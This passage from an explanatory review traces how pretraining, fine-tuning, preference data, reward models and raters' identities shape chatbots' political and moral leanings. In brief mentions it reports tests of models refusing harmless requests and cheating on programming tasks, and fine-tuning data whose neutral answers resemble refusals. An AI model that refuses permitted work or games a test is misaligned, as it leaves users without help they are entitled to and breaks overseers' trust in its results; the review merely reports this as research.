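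The defenders' best evidence is that results from different methods often point the same way. If option order and wording explained everything, some tuned models would land on the left and others on the right. Faulborn and colleagues found no model that was clearly on the right. In the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the tuned models were to the left of the base models, and this general pattern held when the prompt's opening changed. Röttger and colleagues' two models moved a long way across the Political Compass chart but stayed in its left-libertarian quarter. On climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned toward urgent action under both of Chalkidis's methods. Aldahoul and colleagues found a lean in the same direction using another survey and real users' questions.

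Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. Many of these studies force models to choose an answer, and if the statements are unbalanced, a shared tendency to agree could push many models in one direction. But Faulborn and colleagues guarded against this by using reversed statements, and Aldahoul and colleagues asked real questions that did not force a choice. So it is reasonable to conclude that many tuned chatbots lean left of the American centre when they take a political side, and that tuning often moves models in that direction.

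The size of the lean is much less certain, because it can change severalfold with the phrasing of a supposedly neutral prompt. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which apply to a particular model doing a particular task. The claim that GPT 5.4 mini leans slightly toward climate urgency when users ask it for information is safer than a claim about the model's overall politics.

Most of the finer demographic claims do not hold up. The gap between rich and poor in text-davinci-003's scores is tiny given how sensitive the method is to presentation. The weak match with older and widowed people probably reflects how unevenly those groups answer. The surveys also cannot support the claim that OpenAI's models got their political leanings from its contractors.

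Comparing a base model with its tuned version is more useful for tracing where a lean came from. If the tuned version is further left, something in the training between them probably caused the shift. But that training usually has several stages, and surveying only the two versions cannot show which stage was responsible.

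## At which stage of training a model's values are set

Researchers who train their own models can measure a model's values after each stage, or repeat a stage with one factor changed. This lets them estimate how much the model's values were set before raters compared any of its answers.

### What the base model has already learned

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) counts political documents at each stage of the training data that the Allen Institute for AI published for its Olmo 3 model. The study used AI classifiers to sort large samples into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 6% of the documents in the main pretraining data leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. Later stages contained less political content, but it leaned left more heavily, by 6.28 to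 1 in the examples for supervised fine-tuning and 4.46 to 1 in the comparisons for direct preference optimization (DPO).

The researchers also tested Olmo 3 on 239 statements from European voting advice websites at several points in its training. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight policy issues the statements covered, though often more weakly. Its stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, where 1 is a perfect match, and fine-tuning raised this only to 0.96.

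These correlations don't show which data caused the lean. The stances in three developers' pretraining collections were so similar (0.96 on average) that Olmo 3 would probably match text it wasn't trained on almost as well. Counting left-leaning documents in comparison data isn't enough either, because the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

A base model's lean is also more a tendency to continue in whatever voice the text suggests than a settled opinion. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The tuned version described the policy and listed the main aspects of the presidency. Meta used both supervised fine-tuning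 and DPO, so either could have taught the tuned version to stay neutral.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that noise from incoherent answers may cause tests to understate a base model's political lean. Later training may then appear to add a lean when it only made an existing one easier to measure.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' values during training instead of only at the end. The study started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. It used 550 questions from PRISM, the dataset Elle used to compare reward models with people. The questions call for a judgment and cover 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each.

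At regular intervals, the model generated five free-form answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's position on a topic is the average of these probabilities, so a change of 0.38 means that a stance became 38 percentage points more probable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

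Supervised fine-tuning moved these positions quickly, in a direction that depended on the examples. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised neutral answers on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers generated by another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15.

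Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. But of the conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, and the models picked up these tendencies. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions.

These results count against the small-pool claim only if that claim is about the people who compare answers. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors also wrote example answers for InstructGPT, so their habits could have entered the model at this stage too. The models in this experiment may also have been influenced by OpenAI's raters, because they were trained to imitate answers from models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

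### What preference data adds

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two public sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings, and the human comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model, and SimPO is a simplified form of DPO that does not refer back to the starting model. The researchers conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" change in values.

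Some of the changes they report are too large for that description. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO. Both exceed the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca.

They attribute the smaller effect to the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually express nearly the same values and differ mainly in length, tone or style. This limits what any rater can pass on. If two answers about immigration are equally welcoming, a rater who wants closed borders cannot record that view.

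To test this, they built pairs of answers that differed clearly in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. They labelled the supportive answer as the chosen one in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer in the other.

| Change in supportive answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
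| UltraFeedback, immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| UltraFeedback, climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Built data, abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Built data, immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Built data, climate action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |

The rows for the built data show the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat, with the supportive answers chosen. DPO fits the explanation very well, since it hardly increased support with ordinary data but increased it greatly with the built data. It also increased opposition to abortion by 0.90 when the opposing answers were chosen, almost entirely by reducing neutral answers.

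PPO and SimPO fit it less well. In five of their six comparisons in the table, UltraFeedback increased support more than the built data did, although its answers differ less in values. Perhaps UltraFeedback rewarded the models for answering at all. Its ratings favour helpfulness, so a model that had learned from WildChat to avoid taking a position would have to take one more often to score well. If so, a preference for helpful answers can change the political positions a model expresses even when nobody rated those positions.

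Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The starting model also mattered. When the constructed data favoured answers opposing progressive economic and social policies, PPO raised opposition to those policies by 0.06 in the model fine-tuned on WildChat and by 0.54 in the one fine-tuned on Alpaca. Preference comparisons can therefore overturn the values a model learned in fine-tuning, depending on the algorithm, its settings and the examples used earlier.

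### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated what it keeps from that origin. An ordinary question has too many possible answers to list, but one-word answers can be searched exhaustively. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the results.

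Earlier work applied this method to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general on ten leading reward models, using 54 variations of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), or with communion, meaning relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). When the question was about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

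The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words, which concern relationships, and no agency words. Those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The underlying language models differed in the same way. Llama gave agency words a relatively higher probability than Gemma did, even in the base versions, which had learned only to predict text.

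To test whether raters' choices could remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different source, more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome it.

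Large developers have had more data than that since at least 2022, so their raters could have outweighed a difference like this one. But a third reward model, built on Qwen, still differed from both the others after about 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma pair still differed widely after more than 630,000, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

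One-word answers are a narrow test of values, since a reward model that scores "Love" above "Freedom" won't necessarily prefer the more communal of two answers about parental leave. The experiment is still strong evidence that identical ratings can produce different reward models. That finding may also help explain why the reward models Elle surveyed resembled base models more than OpenAI's tuned chatbots.

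Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a test of tact. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star, and the model picks one of eight phrases to say about it, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many choices like this, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how it came across. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of starting model (Llama or Qwen), preference data (UltraFeedback or Anthropic's human comparisons) and training method (DPO or PPO).

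The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback data or algorithm. Replacing human raters with GPT-4 appears to have made less difference than replacing Llama with Qwen. However, the PPO versions all used the same ready-made reward model, so the two datasets gave those versions prompts and example answers but not scores. This probably made the raters seem less important than they were.

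*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning datasets of different models and found that the models mostly kept the biases from their own pretraining. These were cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgment) rather than political or moral positions, which may explain why Bhatia and colleagues found instead that fine-tuning data made a large difference. Their clearest result was about how often a model stays neutral. Fine-tuning may largely decide whether a model takes a side, while pretraining has more influence on which side it takes, as the results for Olmo 3 also suggest.

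### Whether training on truth adds a political lean

Developers commonly tell raters to prefer true answers, which sounds politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, without using anyone's preferences between answers. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

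The true and false statements came from four datasets: school science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models. The researchers trained base models of three sizes from the Pythia family on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

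The regression estimates imply a gap in favour of left-leaning statements of about 0.23 on labor unions and an unremarkable 0.07 on climate change. This counts against one possible explanation for the lean, that the facts favour the left on some subjects, because that is much easier to argue for climate change than for labor unions.

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the datasets contained political material. They found it in only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The other was that the true statements shared a style with left-leaning ones. To check this, they trained a simple model that learned only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset, but it did not show a matching pattern on the other three.

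The test statements may be part of the problem. GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like a textbook. Fulay and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that their definition of "political" is centred on the United States. The base models may also contribute. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia.

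The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a political lean even when no rater has expressed a political preference. A conservative rater who rewards accuracy might therefore help train a more liberal chatbot, even if neither the rater nor the developer who asked for accuracy wanted that. The cause of the lean is still unknown, so the experiment does not show that truth itself leans left.

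### How much is left for the raters to explain

Part of what critics blame on raters therefore comes from the base model's training text, the example answers and the choice of which answers to compare. This helps explain why chatbots from several countries share a political lean. Raters' habits probably influence a chatbot's manner more than its politics.

But these experiments used small models and public datasets, and AI models produced much of the preference data. A large developer can collect many rounds of new comparisons between its own model's answers, using prompts about the subjects it cares about. If it asks raters to choose between answers that take different positions on abortion, their choices could matter as much as the comparisons constructed for the experiments did.

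The closest evidence from a developer's own training process comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2026, the team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through all the later stages. The two sets behaved very similarly in tests of how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, made the wrong choice in a dilemma or cheated on a programming task.

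The researchers had not expected this, and they warned against assuming that it holds for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. They tested safety-related behaviour, not political or moral opinions, so raters may have had more influence on those opinions.

Knowing the stage at which a model acquired a trait does not always reveal the trait's source. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that when fine-tuning causes an unwanted trait, removing the examples that display it often works surprisingly badly. A model can evidently pick up a trait from examples that don't appear to contain it, which makes it hard to trace a value back to the person who wrote or chose a particular answer.

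## Experiments that change who does the rating

Few researchers have trained the same model on ratings from different groups of real people to see whether the resulting chatbots differ. Others have measured how far groups disagree about chatbots' answers, which gives some idea of how much the choice of raters could matter.

### Separate models for men and women, liberals and conservatives

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the study-recruitment website Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The answers came from a model with no safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told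 to answer as a believer in patriarchy or a Republican voter, and sometimes as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. The answers therefore differed clearly in values, unlike most answers in the public datasets Bhatia and colleagues used.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. The 18% difference the paper reports is a difference in odds, so if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White ones. Ratings did not differ significantly between people in Germany and the United States on any of the five qualities.

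The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train separate versions of seven small models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models. Each set of ratings affected only the quality being rated. For example, using women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

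Conservatives and Black participants were more willing to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps training on lenient ratings changes a model less. The scoring may also be responsible, because GPT-4o-mini did it. If Black participants recognized emotional awareness in ways of speaking that GPT-4o-mini missed, a model that had learned their preferences well would score lower. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but a check that small can't rule this out.

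### Disagreement within groups

Averages for men and women say little about individuals if people within each group disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, a form of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled and assigned to the answers at random. An α of 1 means people always agree about the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one rating is very common. Two people who each call 95% of answers harmless will agree about 90% of the time even if neither reads the answers.

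For toxicity, α was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If people called half of all answers toxic, randomly paired ratings would conflict 50% of the time, and an α of 0.38 would mean that two ratings of the same answer conflict 31% of the time. Knowing that a rater is a woman is therefore a poor guide to how she will rate a particular answer. Some of this disagreement may come from people who would rate the same answer differently a second time, rather than from lasting differences between raters.

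How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than who gave them. The table shows how much several choices changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Combining ratings | Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training algorithm | DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |

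Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters may be an essential safety signal. Another of their results makes this less certain: averaging the ratings also leaves only one label per answer, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, majority votes must often have tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. The majority labels may simply have been noisier, and they also lost information about how strongly people felt.

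Everyone in the study received the same definitions of toxicity and the other qualities, so the results don't show whether rewriting the definitions would have changed the models more than changing the raters did. The gap of 3.4 points may also be larger than it would be for most requests, because men and women probably disagree more about hostile questions on gender than about recipes or computer code.

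### Which model people prefer

Ratings also help developers choose between finished models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models and rate their answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They deliberately gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good. They also encouraged people to raise subjects their own community disagrees about, which is why *Value Drifts* later took its test questions from this dataset.

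The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than among all participants. A small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything they liked, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

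Some of these changes may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were fairly evenly matched, so a different hundred people could easily have produced a different winner. People also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in one region because of what people there asked it. But differences remained when people asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked a version of "Does God exist?"

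Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found the model each group liked best, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. Groups made up only of men, White people or people over 45 tended to make worse choices for everyone else. When 100 White Americans chose, the American population was better off on average than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-White people were worse off.

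No choice of group could have satisfied most people. Even the model Americans picked most often won only 45% of the time they saw it, usually beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance but short of a majority, and it raises the wider problem of combining conflicting preferences.

Before the conversations, people rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little variation. Reflecting the person's own values averaged 54, and those ratings varied much more. The choice of raters should therefore matter less when judging whether an answer is accurate than when judging what it says about abortion.

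### Safety ratings from different groups

In Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues' *DICES Dataset* (2023), 104 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so differences in topic cannot explain differences between raters. The conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of them.

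The raters disagreed a great deal, and the researchers found that some demographic traits mattered more than others. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters were the most consistent by a chance-corrected measure, but White raters were more likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

In-house experts, who also write guidelines for raters, labeled the same conversations. Their label differed from that of the majority of the 104 raters in 34% of cases. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority of raters did in 4%. A developer that replaced these experts with a diverse crowd and followed the majority would therefore have had a more permissive standard. It could avoid this by treating a conversation as unsafe whenever, say, a quarter of raters objected, but then the outcome would depend as much on the threshold as on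 the raters. The proportions would differ for ordinary conversations, because the researchers had selected many provocative ones.

### Diverse raters and uniform answers

Diverse raters make little difference if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the range of models' answers with the range of people's preferences. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose between four answers. One was Llama's usual answer, two expressed opposite values, and one was balanced.

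The values came from two dimensions that researchers use to summarize the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For example, if a user wrote about struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might refer to the support of faith and a secular one to the time healing takes.

People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 models tested were much more alike. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, while only 41% of people's scores fell within the same range. The comparison probably overstates the contrast, because people chose from answers that the researchers had deliberately made different, while the models could write anything. Each person also made only about 14 relevant choices on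 average, so even random choices would have produced some spread.

A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o as a rater with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers hardly changed the Llama models. They expressed the chosen value more than the originals did about as often as chance would predict, even when the training answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". After fine-tuning on these answers, the Llama models expressed the chosen value more than the originals did about 70–90% of the time.

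GPT-4o was a far more single-minded rater than any group of people. Its preference for tradition had little effect when it rated ordinary answers, so hiring more religious raters would probably have had little effect too. Ali and colleagues had asked for answers from opposing points of view, which helps explain why they could detect an influence at all.

### Where "delve" came from

The best-known claim about raters' influence concerns the word "delve", which spread quickly in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, reports that articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, used it 10 to 100 times more than a few years earlier. Willison also describes a theory from the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people speak excellent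 English. If "delve" is common in Nigerian business English, raters there may have taught it to ChatGPT.

Because of the theory, Nigerians who write this way may now face suspicion of using a chatbot. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) objects that describing chatbots' style as African English makes that English seem legitimate only when it does not resemble a chatbot's.

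For the theory to be true, Nigerians must have rated many of ChatGPT's answers, used "delve" more than other English speakers, and preferred answers that contained it. There is little evidence about who the raters were. None of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was Nigerian, and Sama's Kenyan workers did not compare answers. OpenAI has not said who rated the answers of later ChatGPT versions.

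The evidence on whether Nigerians use "delve" more than other English speakers is mixed. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and whose recent spread had no other obvious explanation. They searched collections of English from different countries and did not find these words especially common in any country's collection, but most of the collections contain only about a million words, which is small for studying rare words. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in American ones, but the Nigerian figure is based on five occurrences.

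In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters prefer the words that a tuned Llama model used more than its base model. The word "nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. After removing careless responses, the researchers found that participants had chosen the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

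Training can amplify a preference this slight. Under the DPO formula with a β of 0.1, a 52.4% preference would turn even odds between two answers into about 2.6 to 1. This is far less than the rise of more than 80-fold for "nuanced", and participants tended to reject abstracts that contained that word. The experiment also did not test "delve", because the researchers excluded it in case people now associate it with AI. They recruited no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so they could not tell whether people there would have had the same preference.

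Chooi's study comes closer to testing the effect of raters' nationality. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Meta used Scale's workers, as Chooi assumes, Nigerians could have rated answers for Llama 2 but probably not for Llama 3.1. The study compared how often two-word sequences appeared in the models' writing and in Nigerian and American texts. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Tuning moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Like writers of formal Nigerian English, the tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, writing "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's".

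This is reasonable evidence that something in Llama 2's tuning made its style more formal, and Nigerian raters are one possible cause. But Meta may also have changed the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as dialect. The result for "delve" itself goes against the theory. The tuned Llama 3.1 used it 12 times in about 244,000 words, while the tuned Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000. Chooi considers these counts too small to settle the question.

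Several other explanations don't depend on where raters live. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have picked up their generation's vocabulary. The task could also favor the overused words, since someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality. Or the models could have learned these words from example answers before anyone compared their output. Tuning probably causes much of the overuse, but the claim that it came from African raters' English remains unproven. A fairer test would give the same pairs of texts to Nigerian and American raters.

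### When raters' identity matters

Ali and colleagues used a divisive subject, answers that expressed opposing values, and definitions broad enough to leave raters discretion. Raters' identity had a good chance to matter under these conditions, yet replacing one group with another changed the models' behaviour by only about 3 to 5 points. The effect could be larger on a question that divides people more sharply, such as abortion, and is probably smaller for ordinary writing tasks.

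In a pool of about 40 people, chance differences between individuals are typically larger than the 5-point gap between women and men in calling an answer toxic. So the particular people a developer hires can matter more than their gender. In a pool of thousands, individual differences largely cancel out, but the gap between women and men remains.

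## Whether ratings record stable preferences

The small-pool claim and the guidelines claim both assume that a rater who picks an answer really judges it to be better, whether by personal taste or by the developer's instructions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false, because people asked for a judgment usually supply one even if they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that ratings contain preferences before debating how to combine them.

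In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one survey to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that people often form preferences while being asked about them.

### What can lie behind a rating

In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored chatbots' answers, some people scored the same answer more than once. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A single opinion of the greeting is unlikely to have produced all three scores. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no opinion.

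Another participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model. The chatbot said it had no strong opinion, and the participant scored this reply 87 once and 54 another time. The reply looks balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues call this kind of preference constructed, because the person forms it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

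Raters may also understand the criteria differently. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one answer lists the benefits to claim while another offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative might score the first answer higher, while one who takes it to mean supportive might favor the second. The two raters could have identical values and would agree if the guidelines said which meaning to use.

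A rater with a stable preference would give the sympathetic answer about 80 today, next month, and if the user had phrased the request differently. The score should also fit the rater's other opinions and predict which answer the rater would choose in practice.

### What consistency tests can detect

To tell these cases apart, researchers can repeat a question later, reword it, or change the order of the answers. Large changes over time suggest a non-attitude, particularly if the answer being rated gives people little to have an opinion about. If the score changes with the wording, the preference is probably constructed. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives an example from survey research, where asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. A rater whose choice changes when two answers swap places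 may be favouring a position on the screen.

None of these tests can detect whether raters understand the criteria differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass them all. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of chatbot answers for similarity on a five-point scale. Nobody's rating changed by more than one point when they saw a pair again in reverse order, yet the correlation between different people's ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. Each rater may have had a consistent idea of similarity that differed from the others'. To find out, researchers would have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to many related questions.

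### Two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of PRISM ratings in which the same person scored answers to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these pairs also had identical answers. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better. In 44 of the 65 pairs, the answers also came from the same model, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They attributed the other four to carelessness or confusion, such as when someone gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. They based the classifications on their own judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. The pairs were selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are.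 PRISM participants usually saw several answers side by side, so the greeting may have scored 10 beside better answers and 100 beside worse ones.

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts is, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning. They found three pairs, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

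It is debatable whether such prompts are equivalent, and one researcher made that decision alone. "Maximize power" might sound like an engineering goal to someone who knows little about reactors. But then the rater would be reacting to the wording and not to the danger.

Both datasets probably contain more unstable ratings than a developer's own data would. PRISM deliberately gave people no guidelines, and Li and colleagues told raters to use their own values on prompts chosen to be borderline. A rater who follows detailed guidelines can be consistent without having a personal opinion about the answer.

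### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. However, the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

They measured each rater's inconsistency separately for themes such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within a theme) / (variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

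A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. A low ratio means the rater scores prompts on that theme similarly. The researchers then divided raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so leaving out the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results. Leaving out a random half of the raters would probably also have changed some verdicts, especially with so many borderline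 prompts, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

The more consistent raters judged the prompts to be more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive, rather than averaging out as random noise would. However, their ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts, so careful distinctions can look like instability. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a question about methods will look less consistent than one who gives 95 to anything that mentions self-harm, even if the first rater would give the same scores a month later.

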